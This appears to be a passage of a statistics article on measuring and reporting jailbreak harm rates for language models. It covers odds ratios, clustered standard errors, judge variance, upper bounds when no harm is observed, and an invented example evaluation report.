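Marginal odds ratios from different benchmarks can rank attacks in the wrong order. For example, an attack that triples every prompt's odds has a marginal odds ratio of 1.77 on a benchmark with a standard deviation of 3, while an attack that only doubles them has a higher ratio, 1.84, on a benchmark with a standard deviation of 1.

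The conditional odds ratio carries over in these examples only because the attack has the same effect on every prompt. Suppose instead that the attack multiplies the odds of harm by 6 for fraud requests and has no effect on weapons requests. If all requests have a 10% harm rate without the attack, it raises the rate for fraud requests to 40%. Fraud requests make up 80% of the first benchmark and 20% of the second.

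| | First benchmark | Second benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rate with attack | 34% | 16% |
| Risk difference | 24 points | 6 points |
| Marginal odds ratio | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| Average conditional odds ratio (averaged on the log scale) | 4.2 | 1.4 |

The rates by category, 40% and 10%, carry over from one benchmark to the other, but the overall figures do not. An evaluator who has run only the first benchmark can predict the second's overall rate of 16% by weighting the category rates by the second benchmark's mix (0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10%). This calculation, which is standardisation with a new set of weights, requires that prompts within a category be similar in the two benchmarks, and that the first benchmark include every category found in the second.

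## How uncertain is a rate built from correlated responses?

Even after choosing a population of prompts, an evaluator tests only a sample of it. Suppose the evaluator samples 100 prompts from the running example (α = −4, σ = 2, no attack) and collects 50 responses to each. The true mean rate is 6.8%. The usual formula for the standard error of a proportion, √(0.068 × 0.932/5,000), gives 0.36 percentage points. The correct standard error is about 1.3 points, because 50 responses to one prompt provide much less information than single responses to 50 prompts.

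### Variance between and within prompts

Write n for the number of prompts, m for the number of responses to each, and μ for the mean rate. The share of harmful responses to a randomly drawn prompt varies for two reasons. Prompts differ in p_i, which contributes Var(p_i). And even for a known p_i, the share among m independent responses has variance p_i(1 − p_i)/m. The law of total variance says that the two parts add up. The overall rate averages n such shares, so

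Var(rate) = Var(p_i)/n + E[p_i(1 − p_i)]/(nm),

where E[ ] is the average over prompts. In the example, Var(p_i) is 0.0159 and the average of p_i(1 − p_i) is 0.0472. The first term is therefore 0.000159 and the second is 0.000009. The square root of their sum is 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points, and about 94% of the variance comes from the choice of prompts.

The intraclass correlation (ICC), ρ = Var(p_i)/[μ(1 − μ)], is about 0.25 here. Substituting it into the formula gives

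Var(rate) = [μ(1 − μ)/(nm)] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first factor is the naive variance, and the second is the design effect, which is how much clustering multiplies that variance. With 50 responses per prompt, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.25, or about 13, so the naive standard error is too small by a factor of √13, or about 3.6. The 5,000 responses give about as much information as single responses to 375 different prompts.

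Even a weak correlation matters when clusters are large. In Kaur's example, 25 prompts per template with an ICC of 0.1 give a design effect of 3.4. Kaur also reviewed nine public disclosures about frontier models, and none reported how strongly responses were correlated, so readers could not correct for it themselves.

### More prompts or more responses?

| Prompts | Responses per prompt | Total responses | Standard error (points) |
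| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 1.28 |
| 100 | Unlimited | – | 1.26 |
| 200 | 50 | 10,000 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 0.64 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.36 |

Doubling the responses per prompt from 50 to 100 lowers the standard error by 0.02 points, while spending the same money on 100 more prompts lowers it by 0.38 points. The within-prompt term depends only on the total number of responses, so spreading a fixed total over more prompts always lowers the standard error. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) describes the same trade-off in tests of AI judges.

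Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises sampling more answers per question only until the within-question part of the variance is small compared with the between-question part. If question difficulty is uniform between 0 and 1, two answers per question cut the variance by a third compared with one, six cut it by five ninths, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. In the running example, the limit is three quarters, and ten responses per prompt cut the variance by about two thirds.

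New prompts are not free, since someone has to write and check them. If a new prompt costs as much as c responses, the variance for a given budget is lowest at

m = √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ).

With ρ = 0.25 and c = 10, the best number is five or six responses per prompt. Fifty would be best only if a new prompt cost as much as about 830 responses.

This calculation applies to the mean rate. Estimating ASR@k, or the p_i of particular prompts, does require many responses to each prompt. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) sampled 100 responses for each combination of model, prompt and temperature, and found that estimated failure probabilities were near zero with few samples and stabilized only after a moderate number.

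Lowering the temperature to remove randomness is a bad substitute for collecting more data. Miller considers a true-or-false test in which the model, at temperature zero, always gives its more likely answer, so every probability rounds to 0 or 1. If the probabilities were uniform before rounding, their variance triples, and resampling cannot reduce it. Rounding can also change the mean. In the running example, rounding the harm probabilities this way would lower the rate from 6.8% to 2.3%, because only 2.3% of prompts elicit harm more than half the time. Harm probabilities for long responses do not round this neatly at temperature zero, but an evaluator who wants the rate at the temperature people use should test at that temperature.

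### These prompts or prompts like them

The standard error of 1.3 points is for the mean rate over all prompts of the kind tested, and the naive 0.36 is far too small for that purpose. If the evaluator cares only about these 100 prompts, perhaps because they form a fixed regression test, the choice of prompts adds no uncertainty. The first term of the variance then drops out, and the standard error is 0.31 points, slightly below the naive figure.

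The NIST guidance mentioned earlier is *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026). In it, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues call performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on similar questions "generalized accuracy". They tested 22 frontier models on the GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite benchmarks.

NIST's announcement compares the methods on GPQA-Diamond. The methods differ mainly in the widths of their 95% intervals:

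| Method | Interval for benchmark accuracy | Interval for generalized accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple average, with standard deviation divided by √n | Much too wide | Valid, but the widest |
| Average of repeated trials, without a regression | Valid and much narrower | Narrower |
| GLMM | Not shown | Narrowest |

The simple average gives too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy because its standard deviation includes differences between questions, which add no uncertainty when the questions are fixed. Intervals for generalized accuracy (accuracy on questions like those in the benchmark) are wider, so two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

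In another NIST example, a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading small tables and one about logical fallacies, but the tasks had different variance components. On the table task, repeated answers to the same question were more consistent, and the questions differed more from each other. The table task therefore has the higher ICC, and repeated trials would improve its estimate less.

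These are capability benchmarks, but the two estimands and the variance formula apply equally to harm rates, because a harmful-or-harmless label is also binary. The GLMM's extra precision may not carry over, because it depends on additional assumptions. One is the shape of the distribution of question difficulty, and the mean rate of a rare harm is especially sensitive to that shape.

Published intervals often answer the narrower question without making that clear. Messing lists several agent benchmarks whose error bars reflect only reruns of the same tasks. On the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, such intervals separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Messing's intervals also allow for a different choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agent, and they separate none of the pairs.

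### Clustered standard errors

Evaluators can allow for correlation without estimating ρ. The clustered standard error that Miller recommends starts from the naive variance and adds the products of deviations within each cluster:

SE² = SE²_naive + (1/N²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (Y_ic − Ȳ)(Y_jc − Ȳ),

where N is the total number of responses, Y_ic is the label of response i in cluster c, and Ȳ is the overall rate. This is the sandwich variance of GEE with an independence working correlation, and it grows when responses in a cluster fall on the same side of the average. When every prompt has the same number of responses, there is a shortcut that gives almost the same result: calculate each prompt's share of harmful responses, take the standard deviation of the n shares and divide by √n.

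Miller applied the formula to Anthropic models on three capability benchmarks. The clusters in DROP and RACE-H are questions about the same passage, and those in MGSM are translations of the same maths problem.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Naive error | Clustered error | Ratio | Implied ICC (computed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 0.5 |
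| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 0.1 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 0.3 |

The last column is approximate because it uses the average cluster size. Both reading benchmarks group questions by passage, but the correction is large for one and small for the other. It can also be negligible. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports a median ratio of 1.000 for votes on the comparison site Chatbot Arena, where prompts rarely repeat. Software such as the Python library *evalci* (2026) can compute clustered and paired intervals.

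The evaluator still has to choose the right clusters. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which measures how often AI agents act illegally under EU law, has 600 requests with ten trials each. The requests are variations on 60 originals, so the benchmark clusters its standard errors by original. Clustering by request would have accounted for correlation among the repeated trials but treated the ten versions of each original as independent.

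Near-duplicate attacks cause the same problem, though they rarely fall into tidy groups. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives each pair of attack variants a similarity r_uv between 0 and 1, based on how many components they share, and calculates an effective number of variants:

N_eff = (Σ_v w_v)²/(Σ_u Σ_v w_u w_v r_uv),

where w_v is the weight of variant v. If 50 equally weighted variants all have a similarity of 0.25 to each other, N_eff is 50/13.25, or 3.8, so the formula contains the design effect as a special case. But shared components are only a stand-in for correlated results. Two attacks built from the same parts may break different prompts, and two with nothing in common may break the same ones.

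Clustered standard errors are reliable only with enough clusters. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true value. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors.) With 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. With small clustered samples, both the naive and the clustered intervals contained it too rarely, and bootstrap intervals also performed poorly.

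For independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions that works well for rates near 0 and 1, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. For clustered questions, only a Bayesian beta-binomial model worked at every sample size. The test somewhat favoured this model because the data were simulated from it, using the same priors. But they report that Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than intervals based on the central limit theorem when they changed how they generated the true rates.

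Harm rates are probably a harder case than these simulations, which drew true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1. In the running example, one in ten samples of 100 prompts contains none of the easily broken prompts that produce about a fifth of the harm. Such a sample tends to underestimate both the rate and its standard error, so the evaluator gets no warning.

### Two models on the same prompts

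Differences between prompts matter less in a comparison, because a hard prompt is often hard for both models. Write p_A and p_B for a prompt's harm probabilities under models A and B. If both models receive the same n prompts, with m responses each, the variance of the difference in rates is

[Var(p_A) + Var(p_B) − 2Cov(p_A, p_B)]/n + {E[p_A(1 − p_A)] + E[p_B(1 − p_B)]}/(nm).

With different prompts for each model, the covariance term disappears. Take models A and B from the earlier example, with rates of 6.8% and 13.0% and an odds ratio of 2.72 on every prompt. The standard error of the 6.2-point difference, with 100 prompts per model, is:

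| Responses per prompt from each model | Different prompts | Same prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.2 points | 3.6 points |
| 5 | 2.8 points | 1.7 points |
| 50 | 2.3 points | 0.9 points |

Pairing helps much more with 50 responses per prompt than with one, where it helps little. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the two parts of the variance "data noise", which comes from the choice of prompts, and "prediction noise", which comes from randomness in the responses to each prompt. Pairing reduces only the data noise, so collecting more responses per prompt becomes worthwhile again because it reduces the prediction noise that remains.

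The example is close to the best case, because a constant odds ratio makes the two models' probabilities almost perfectly correlated (0.97). If the correlation were 0.5, the last figure in the table would be 1.7 points. When both models have equal variances, a correlation of 0.5 halves the between-prompt part of the variance. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, but this appears to be an arithmetic slip.)

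To plan a paired test, Miller derives the number of prompts needed to detect a true difference δ:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²,

for a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detection. V is n times the variance above. With five responses per prompt from each model, detecting the 6.2-point difference takes about 62 shared prompts, or about 155 per model if the prompts differ.

Measuring rare harms takes far more prompts. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,670 independent prompts per model, and that AdvBench, with 520 prompts, has less than a one-in-four chance of detecting it. Those figures assume a separate sample of prompts for each model, so a paired design, which tests both models on the same prompts, would need fewer. With small paired samples, however, only the Bayesian intervals achieved the right coverage in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations.

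### Prompts crossed with judges

A standard error clustered by prompt leaves out anything that all the prompts share. If a single judge labels every response, the judge's leniency shifts every prompt's share at once, and no comparison between prompts can reveal it. When J judges each label the responses to all n prompts, the variance of the rate is roughly

σ²_prompt/n + σ²_judge/J + σ²_prompt×judge/(nJ) + noise from repeated calls.

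The third term covers disagreement between judges about particular prompts. Suppose the rates reported by the judges an evaluator might reasonably have used have a standard deviation of 2 points. If we ignore the third term, the standard error for 100 prompts with 50 responses each and one judge is 2.4 points, rather than the 1.3 we would get by ignoring variation between judges altogether. Using ten times as many prompts would lower it only to 2.0, while adding two judges instead would lower it to 1.7.

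Messing's AILuminate study estimates these components from real safety labels. Four AI models answered 36 prompts, and the three judges labelled the responses using five wordings of their instructions and eight repeats. An "item" is one prompt together with one response. About 94% of the labels were "safe".

| Source | Share of the variance of the estimated score |
| --- | --- |
| Judge model | 43.8% |
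| Items, within hazard categories | 20.8% |
| Item × judge | 16.7% |
| Wording of instructions × judge | 12.4% |
| Each other source | under 5% |

The three terms that involve judges make up 73% of the variance. This share ranges from 68% to 83% when any one judge is left out, so no single unusual judge explains it. Wording on its own and repeated calls each contribute less than 0.5%. Across this safety test and a second application on political ideology, the naive standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

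Messing uses the components to project the standard error of other designs. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would lower it by 49% at nine times the cost. Using three judges, all five wordings and eight repeats would lower it by a further 5%, at 120 times the cost of the one-judge, one-wording design. In a separate simulation with Chatbot Arena data, the coverage of naive 95% intervals from one judge and one wording fell to 78% at 2,000 matches, because more data had narrowed the intervals around the wrong value.

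The percentages are less certain than their decimal places imply. Three judges are very few for estimating how much judges vary. The four responses to each prompt also count as separate items, so any correlation between them would make the item component look less important than it is. As with prompts, the interval should include the judge term if the rate is meant to hold for any reasonable judge, but not if the claim is only about the rate that a named judge assigns. In Messing's simulations, the wider intervals that include this term were too cautious for the second purpose, covering a fixed panel's value 99% to 100% of the time.

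### When no response is harmful

If an evaluation finds no harmful responses, the estimated standard error is zero, and the CLT interval runs from 0% to 0%. The standard remedy asks how high the rate could be before a clean result became surprising. The chance of no events in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends for small medical trials:

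p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

Medical researchers know the approximation as the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand discussed in a well-known 1983 paper. In drug safety, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains, n is the number of patients studied. For jailbreaks, n depends on the claim. Suppose that all 5,000 responses to the 100 prompts are harmless:

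| Claim about | Trials | 95% upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The mean rate over these 100 prompts | 5,000 responses | 0.06% |
| The mean rate over prompts like these | 100 prompts | 3% |
| One particular prompt | 50 responses | 6% |

The 3% bound holds however much prompts vary. Each prompt is one independent trial of whether 50 attempts produce any harm, and none of the 100 prompts produced any, so ASR@50 is at most about 3%. The mean rate cannot exceed ASR@50, so the same bound applies to it. If every prompt either always or never produces harm, the two rates are equal, and the 49 responses after the first to each prompt add no information.

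A tighter bound for new prompts requires an assumption about the ICC, because data with no events cannot be used to estimate it. In *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials*, Garcia, Gregorich and colleagues (2017) found no treatment-related adverse events among 2,424 children who had received a total of 10,249 dental treatments, so they reported the bound for three values of the ICC: 0.035% at zero, 0.092% at 0.5 and 0.148% at 1.

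Their method multiplies the rule-of-three bound by the design effect. For the 5,000 clean responses and an ICC of 0.25, it gives an upper bound of 0.8%. Kaur warns that this is a rough approximation and prefers a beta-binomial model, which gives 0.33%. Both are far above the 0.06% bound for independent responses, and either could be too low if the true ICC is higher.

Prompts can also be correlated. Kaur calculates that if 520 independent prompts, the size of AdvBench, produce no harm, the upper bound on the harm rate is 0.57%. If the 520 prompts were instead 52 families of ten paraphrases, the upper bound would have to rise to 5.6% to hold for any correlation within families.

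One harmless response to a prompt is even weaker evidence that the model handles that prompt safely. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. With a single response per request at temperature zero, the model responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 samples per request, it had responded harmfully at least once to 74.0%.

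## Should safety rates be reported marginally or conditionally?

The choice depends on the decision the rate will inform. To forecast how much harm a model will do, a developer needs a marginal rate. To find out whether a persistent user can get one particular answer, it needs to know how p_i varies between prompts. Statisticians have long argued over the same choice in medicine, but their arguments apply only partly to jailbreak tests, because an evaluator can send a model the same prompt hundreds of times, with and without an attack.

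### The argument for marginal estimates

Hubbard, Ahern and colleagues (2010), in *To GEE or Not to GEE*, use a public health example, the effect of a neighbourhood's crime rate on the chance that its residents walk more than two hours a week. A marginal model compares residents of high-crime and low-crime neighbourhoods across the whole population. A mixed model estimates what would happen in a given neighbourhood if its crime rate changed, which requires assumptions that cannot be tested with data.

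The mixed model combines a distribution of outcomes for a given neighbourhood with a distribution of neighbourhood effects. Infinitely many such pairs imply the same observable data, so a larger sample cannot show which pair is right. Jailbreak data have the same limitation because, with m independent responses per prompt, the labels depend on the distribution of p_i only through the averages of p_i, p_i² and so on up to the m-th power.

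Hubbard and colleagues also compare what the two methods estimate when their models are wrong, as most models are. A wrong marginal regression still estimates the curve that the same procedure would produce with data on the entire population, but a wrong mixed model has no such interpretation. They simulated 100 clusters of 100 observations each, in which the effect of the predictor varied with the cluster's random effect, and fitted a mixed model that allowed only the intercept to vary. Its estimate of the population curve was biased, even after averaging over the fitted random effects. An evaluator who assumed that an attack shifts every prompt's log-odds equally would make the same mistake.

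Lumley's slides *Will the real subject-specific odds ratio please stand up?* use an anti-smoking programme to show that the conditional odds ratio depends on which random effects the model includes, while the marginal odds ratio does not. Each participant is assessed three times, so the analyst adds a random effect for the person, which moves the programme's odds ratio further from 1. The odds ratio moves again when the analyst adds an effect for the participant's discussion group, and again with an effect for the doctor who led the discussions.

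The same problem arises in the running example (α = −4, β = 1, σ = 2), where the attack's odds ratio is 2.72 for a given prompt. If that figure averages over system prompts (a developer's standing instructions) whose effects on the log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.5, the attenuation formula implies an odds ratio of about 3.8 for a given prompt under a given system prompt. The marginal odds ratio is 2.05 either way, as long as the populations of prompts and system prompts stay the same.

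### The argument for conditional estimates

Lindsey and Lambert (1998), in *On the appropriateness of marginal models for repeated measurements in clinical trials*, warn that an average curve may not describe any possible patient. A marginal model can show that a treatment is better on average when it is worse for every individual. This complete reversal cannot happen with a harm rate if the evaluator runs the same prompts, weighted the same way, in both conditions, because if the harm rate rises for every prompt, the average must rise too.

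A partial reversal can happen, though. Suppose that 5% of prompts always produce harm and the rest never do. A new safeguard lowers the rate on the first group from 100% to 50% but raises it from 0% to 1% on the others. The mean rate falls from 5% to 3.5%, so a developer who looked only at the mean would release the safeguard, even though it raises the rate on 95% of prompts and increases ASR@100 from 5% to 65%.

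Lindsey and Lambert accept marginal models for descriptive work such as surveys but urge great care in using them for experiments such as clinical trials. By that standard, a harm rate in ordinary traffic can be reported marginally, but a test of a safeguard needs more than a marginal comparison.

Lee and Nelder (2004), in *Conditional and Marginal Models*, go further and treat the conditional model as fundamental, because marginal predictions can be derived from it. In the running example, α, β and σ are enough to calculate the mean rates of 6.8% and 13.0%, every quantile of p_i, and ASR@k for any k. The quantiles and ASR@k can't be calculated from the two mean rates alone. Lee and Nelder also blame much of the dispute on comparing unlike quantities, which fits the confusion over odds ratios in safety evaluations.

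Hubbard and colleagues' simulation is the best answer to Lee and Nelder because it shows that marginal predictions derived from a wrong conditional model can also be wrong. But Hubbard and colleagues' criticism is strongest when the predictor is constant within each cluster. In their example, each neighbourhood has only one crime rate, so the data can't show how outcomes in the same neighbourhood would differ at another crime rate, and the conditional estimate depends on the assumed distribution of random effects. Harm category is similarly fixed for each prompt, but attacks and safeguards are not, because the evaluator can run the same prompt with and without them.

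Repeated responses also let an evaluator estimate some conditional quantities without a mixed model. With at least k independent responses per prompt, the evaluator can estimate ASR@k without assuming any distribution for p_i. That assumption is needed only to extrapolate to more attempts or to estimate quantiles of p_i from a few responses per prompt.

### What drug regulators ask for

Drug regulators want companies to decide what a trial will estimate before it starts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its counterparts abroad have agreed on an order of work, set out in the FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). A company first states the trial's objective, then defines the estimand, and only then chooses a method of estimation. Sensitivity analyses come last and must target the same estimand, so that any difference in results comes from a change in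 assumptions.

A company running a drug trial must also decide how to treat events that change what its measurements mean, such as a patient switching drugs. Similar events occur in jailbreak tests, for example when a provider suspends accounts after 20 flagged requests. An evaluator without this limit might measure ASR@100, the attack success rate within 100 attempts, but an attacker with one account might be suspended before making 100 attempts. Counting every attempt after a suspension as a failure gives the rate under the provider's rules, while ignoring suspensions gives the rate for an attacker with many accounts. Both are reasonable estimands, but the evaluator should choose between them before seeing the results.

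In *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023), the FDA asks companies to specify whether the effect of interest is conditional or unconditional, its word for marginal. It gives the example of a hypothetical drug with an odds ratio of 8.0 both among patients who have a certain biomarker and among those who don't, but 4.8 among all patients together.

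The FDA accepts both unconditional (marginal) and conditional effects but is more cautious about conditional ones. A company can estimate an unconditional effect with standardisation or another method that requires few assumptions beyond those of an unadjusted comparison. The FDA advises companies that want to estimate a conditional effect with a nonlinear regression to discuss the plan with reviewers, and warns that such estimates can be hard to interpret if the model is wrong and the effect differs substantially between subgroups.

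This guidance is not binding, and it excludes repeated measurements on the same patient. "Conditional" here means given a patient's characteristics at the start of the trial, rather than given a cluster. The guidance is therefore a precedent for naming the estimand in advance, but not for choosing a particular estimand for a jailbreak test.

### Expected harm in ordinary use

To forecast harm, a developer needs the traffic-weighted mean rate, Σ w_i p_i. Multiplying it by the number of requests gives the expected number of harmful responses. If the running example described real traffic, a million requests would produce about 68,000 harmful responses, but a forecast based on the typical-prompt rate of 1.8% would be only 18,000.

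A critic could say that the mean is a poor measure of harm because it counts every harmful response equally. In Larsen's test of Llama 3.1 8B, most of the compliance seems to have come from requests that touched on copyright. Getting the model to refuse those requests would greatly reduce the headline rate without making the model any safer on weapons.

The plain mean ignores severity, as the objection says, but so does the typical-prompt rate. If s_i is the severity of a harmful response to prompt i, the expected harm per request is Σ w_i s_i p_i, which is still a marginal quantity. People will disagree about s_i, so publishing a rate for each category of harm is safer. Nguyen and colleagues likewise recommend reporting severity separately from compliance.

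### A determined attacker with one goal

For an attacker who wants one particular answer, the relevant quantity is the probability that at least one of k attempts at that goal succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p_i)^k if attempts are independent. *Distillability of LLM Security Logic* (2025) similarly treats the attack success rate as a property of a specific prompt on a specific model. A defender who doesn't know the attacker's goal can use ASR@k.

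The mean rate can make the risk from repeated attempts look too low or too high. In the running example, the mean of 6.8% is small next to the ASR@100 of 69%, but putting it into the formula for repeated attempts gives a figure far above 69%.

Real attackers learn from refusals, so p_i changes from one attempt to the next and the formula no longer applies. Evaluators can still estimate the share of goals reached within a budget of k responses by running the whole adaptive attack on each goal and recording whether it succeeds. This method doesn't assume that attempts are independent. The result applies only to the attack tested, so a more skilled attacker may succeed more often.

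Some attackers want a prompt that works reliably, perhaps to share it with others. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes a success rate that depends on k_eval, the number of times the evaluator repeats the check on each prompt. More repeats make the criterion stricter and remove prompts that succeeded once by luck, so the rate falls as k_eval rises, whereas ASR@k rises with k. In the strictest version, a prompt must succeed every time, and the rate is the average of p_i^k. For the five invented prompts at the start of this discussion, which have a mean rate of 40%, ten attempts give 66% for at least one success and 13% for ten out of ten.

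### A safeguard's effect on a given prompt

Developers often want to know how a safeguard affects a particular prompt, such as one from an incident report. The estimand is then the difference between that prompt's p_i with and without the safeguard. The average effect can be small even when the effects on individual prompts are large. On SafetyBench, the ChatGPT website and the API typically differed by about 20 percentage points on the same question, but their averages differed by only 2.6 points.

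The conditional odds ratio from a mixed model can also mislead here, because it applies to the prompt in question only if the safeguard changes every prompt's odds by the same factor.

Estimates for single prompts are noisy, and among hundreds of prompts some will appear to change by chance. But an evaluator, unlike a doctor with a patient, can repeat the experiment on the same prompt as often as necessary. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 10% on one prompt, the evaluator needs about 200 responses with the safeguard and 200 without. To avoid mistaking chance variation for a real change, the evaluator can use one batch of responses to select the prompts that seem to have changed and a fresh batch to measure the change. If fresh responses are too expensive, the evaluator can fit a mixed model with a random slope for each prompt, which pulls the noisiest differences towards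 the average.

### Ranking models

Suppose an evaluator compares model A from the running example with a third invented model, C, which has α = −3.5 and σ = 1. Prompts differ less in their effect on C than on A.

| | Model A | Model C | Safer model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical-prompt rate | 1.8% | 2.9% | A |
| Mean rate | 6.8% | 4.5% | C |
| ASR@100 | 69% | 86% | A |

Model C would cause less harm if users sent each of these prompts once, but a persistent attacker would succeed on more of the prompts with Model C. A ranking for ordinary use should compare mean rates over one stated population of prompts, and a ranking for resistance to attack should compare ASR@k with equal budgets. A developer whose model places differently in the two rankings should publish both results.

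Conditional odds ratios have an advantage for ranking models only if the odds ratio between two models is the same for every prompt. The comparison then does not depend on the benchmark's mix of easy and hard prompts, and it can include models tested on different but overlapping sets. Models A and C do not meet this condition, because they differ in spread and the odds ratio between them therefore varies from prompt to prompt. When the test sets differ, the evaluator can fit a statistical model that allows for this variation and then standardise each AI model's rate to the same population of prompts.

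### Replacing odds ratios with risk differences

Some researchers avoid these problems by giving up odds ratios. Karlson and Jann searched the *American Sociological Review* for 2010 to 2021 and found "odds ratio" in 41 articles, only nine of them from 2016 or later. "Marginal effect", which in this literature usually means a difference in probability, appeared in 11 articles, nine of them from 2016 or later.

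The change removes the main source of confusion, since readers no longer need to know σ or which random effects the analyst included, but they still need to know the population. In the FDA's example, the odds ratio is 8.0 both for patients with the biomarker and for those without it, but the drug raises the success rate from 33.3% to 80.0% in one group (46.7 points) and from 4.0% to 25.0% in the other (21.0 points).

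A risk difference can hide a large relative change when rates are near zero. Suppose one safeguard lowers a harm rate from 10.09% to 10%, and another from 0.1% to 0.01%. Each removes 0.09 percentage points, or 900 harmful responses per million requests, so they reduce expected harm equally. But if all prompts are equally easy to break, the second safeguard cuts the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds from 63% to about 10%, while the first leaves it at nearly 100%.

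Publishing both rates solves most of this problem, because readers can then calculate the difference and the ratio. The ratio is unstable, though, when one condition has only a few harmful responses. If a condition has none, an upper bound on its rate is more informative than any ratio.

Karlson and Jann prefer to report marginal odds ratios alongside risk differences, because differences depend on how common the outcome is. Their own data show how much the choice of measure can matter. They compared how strongly a parent's college degree predicts a child's in the United States and Denmark, after adjusting for academic ability:

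| Measure | United States | Denmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional odds ratio | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Marginal odds ratio | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Risk difference | 17 points | 20 points |

The American gap is larger, equal or smaller depending on the measure, but none of the differences between the countries is statistically significant. Safety reports should give the risk difference and the two rates first, because many of their readers mistake an odds ratio for a risk ratio. A conditional odds ratio is still useful to readers who want to compare results on the same prompt, if the report labels it as conditional.

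### Recommendations for jailbreak evaluations

Existing proposals for reporting jailbreak rates address different parts of the problem:

| Proposal | What evaluators should state | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chouldechova and colleagues | Population of goals, success criterion, estimand, judge's errors for each model and attack | Whether a regression effect is marginal or conditional |
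| Nguyen and colleagues | Whether ASR counts goals or responses, number of attempts, success at several budgets | The same, and how to weight the goals |
| Maple and colleagues | Rate for each attack setting, with the best, mean and union | The same, and how to weight the goals |
| *The Great Pretender* | Number of repeated checks per prompt | The same, and how to weight the goals |
| *Distillability of LLM Security Logic* | Rate for each prompt, which is conditional | How to combine the prompts |

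Chouldechova and colleagues come closest to settling whether to report marginal or conditional rates. They define each rate as a probability for a goal drawn from a stated distribution, which makes it marginal over goals, and they ask for comparable estimands. An evaluator who followed this advice strictly would have to say whether a regression's odds ratio is marginal or conditional, but their recommendations don't mention this. NIST's distinction between a fixed benchmark and similar questions is about which prompts a rate covers, so it doesn't settle the choice either.

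It is already practical to publish both marginal and conditional estimates, as Ford and colleagues do in *Same Model, Different Weakness*. The raw rates are also a safeguard when a mixed model does not fully converge, as happened in their *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*.

### An example report

The following invented report uses the running example. The figures are the values that an evaluation of this design would produce on average.

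The population is 500 harmful requests, drawn at random from a published pool without near-duplicates. Each request has equal weight. The rates do not describe ordinary traffic.

The evaluator samples ten independent responses to each request without the attack and ten with it, at the model's default settings. One named judge labels all the responses, and human reviewers check the labels to estimate its error rates separately with and without the attack.

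**Primary estimand, chosen in advance.** The difference in mean harm rate over the pool, with and without the attack.

| | Without attack | With attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean rate (95% interval, clustered by prompt) | 6.8% (5.5% to 8.0%) | 13.0% (11.1% to 14.8%) |
| Median p_i | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| 90th percentile of p_i | 19% | 39% |
| 99th percentile of p_i | 66% | 84% |
| ASR@10 (95% interval) | 30% (26% to 34%) | 46% (42% to 50%) |

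| Effect of the attack | Estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Risk difference, standardised to the pool | 6.2 points (5.0 to 7.4) |
| Risk ratio, standardised to the pool | 1.9 |
| Marginal odds ratio | 2.05 |
| Conditional odds ratio, same prompt | 2.72 (2.3 to 3.2) |
| Standard deviation of prompt shifts, σ | 2.0 |

Every prompt has ten responses in each condition and equal weight, so the standardised difference is the difference between the two raw rates. The mean rates, ASR@10, the risk difference, the risk ratio and the marginal odds ratio come directly from the labels. The percentiles, the conditional odds ratio and σ come from a mixed model with normally distributed shifts. The conditional odds ratio also assumes that the attack has the same effect on every prompt's log-odds. If the data showed that the effect varied between prompts, the evaluator would add a random slope and report its standard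 deviation.

The report leaves out ASR@100 because ten responses per prompt are too few to measure it, and a forecast from them would depend heavily on the assumed distribution of p_i. An evaluator who needs the figure should collect 100 responses per prompt, on a random subset of the prompts if necessary. If the pool covers several categories of harm, the report should also give a mean rate for each.
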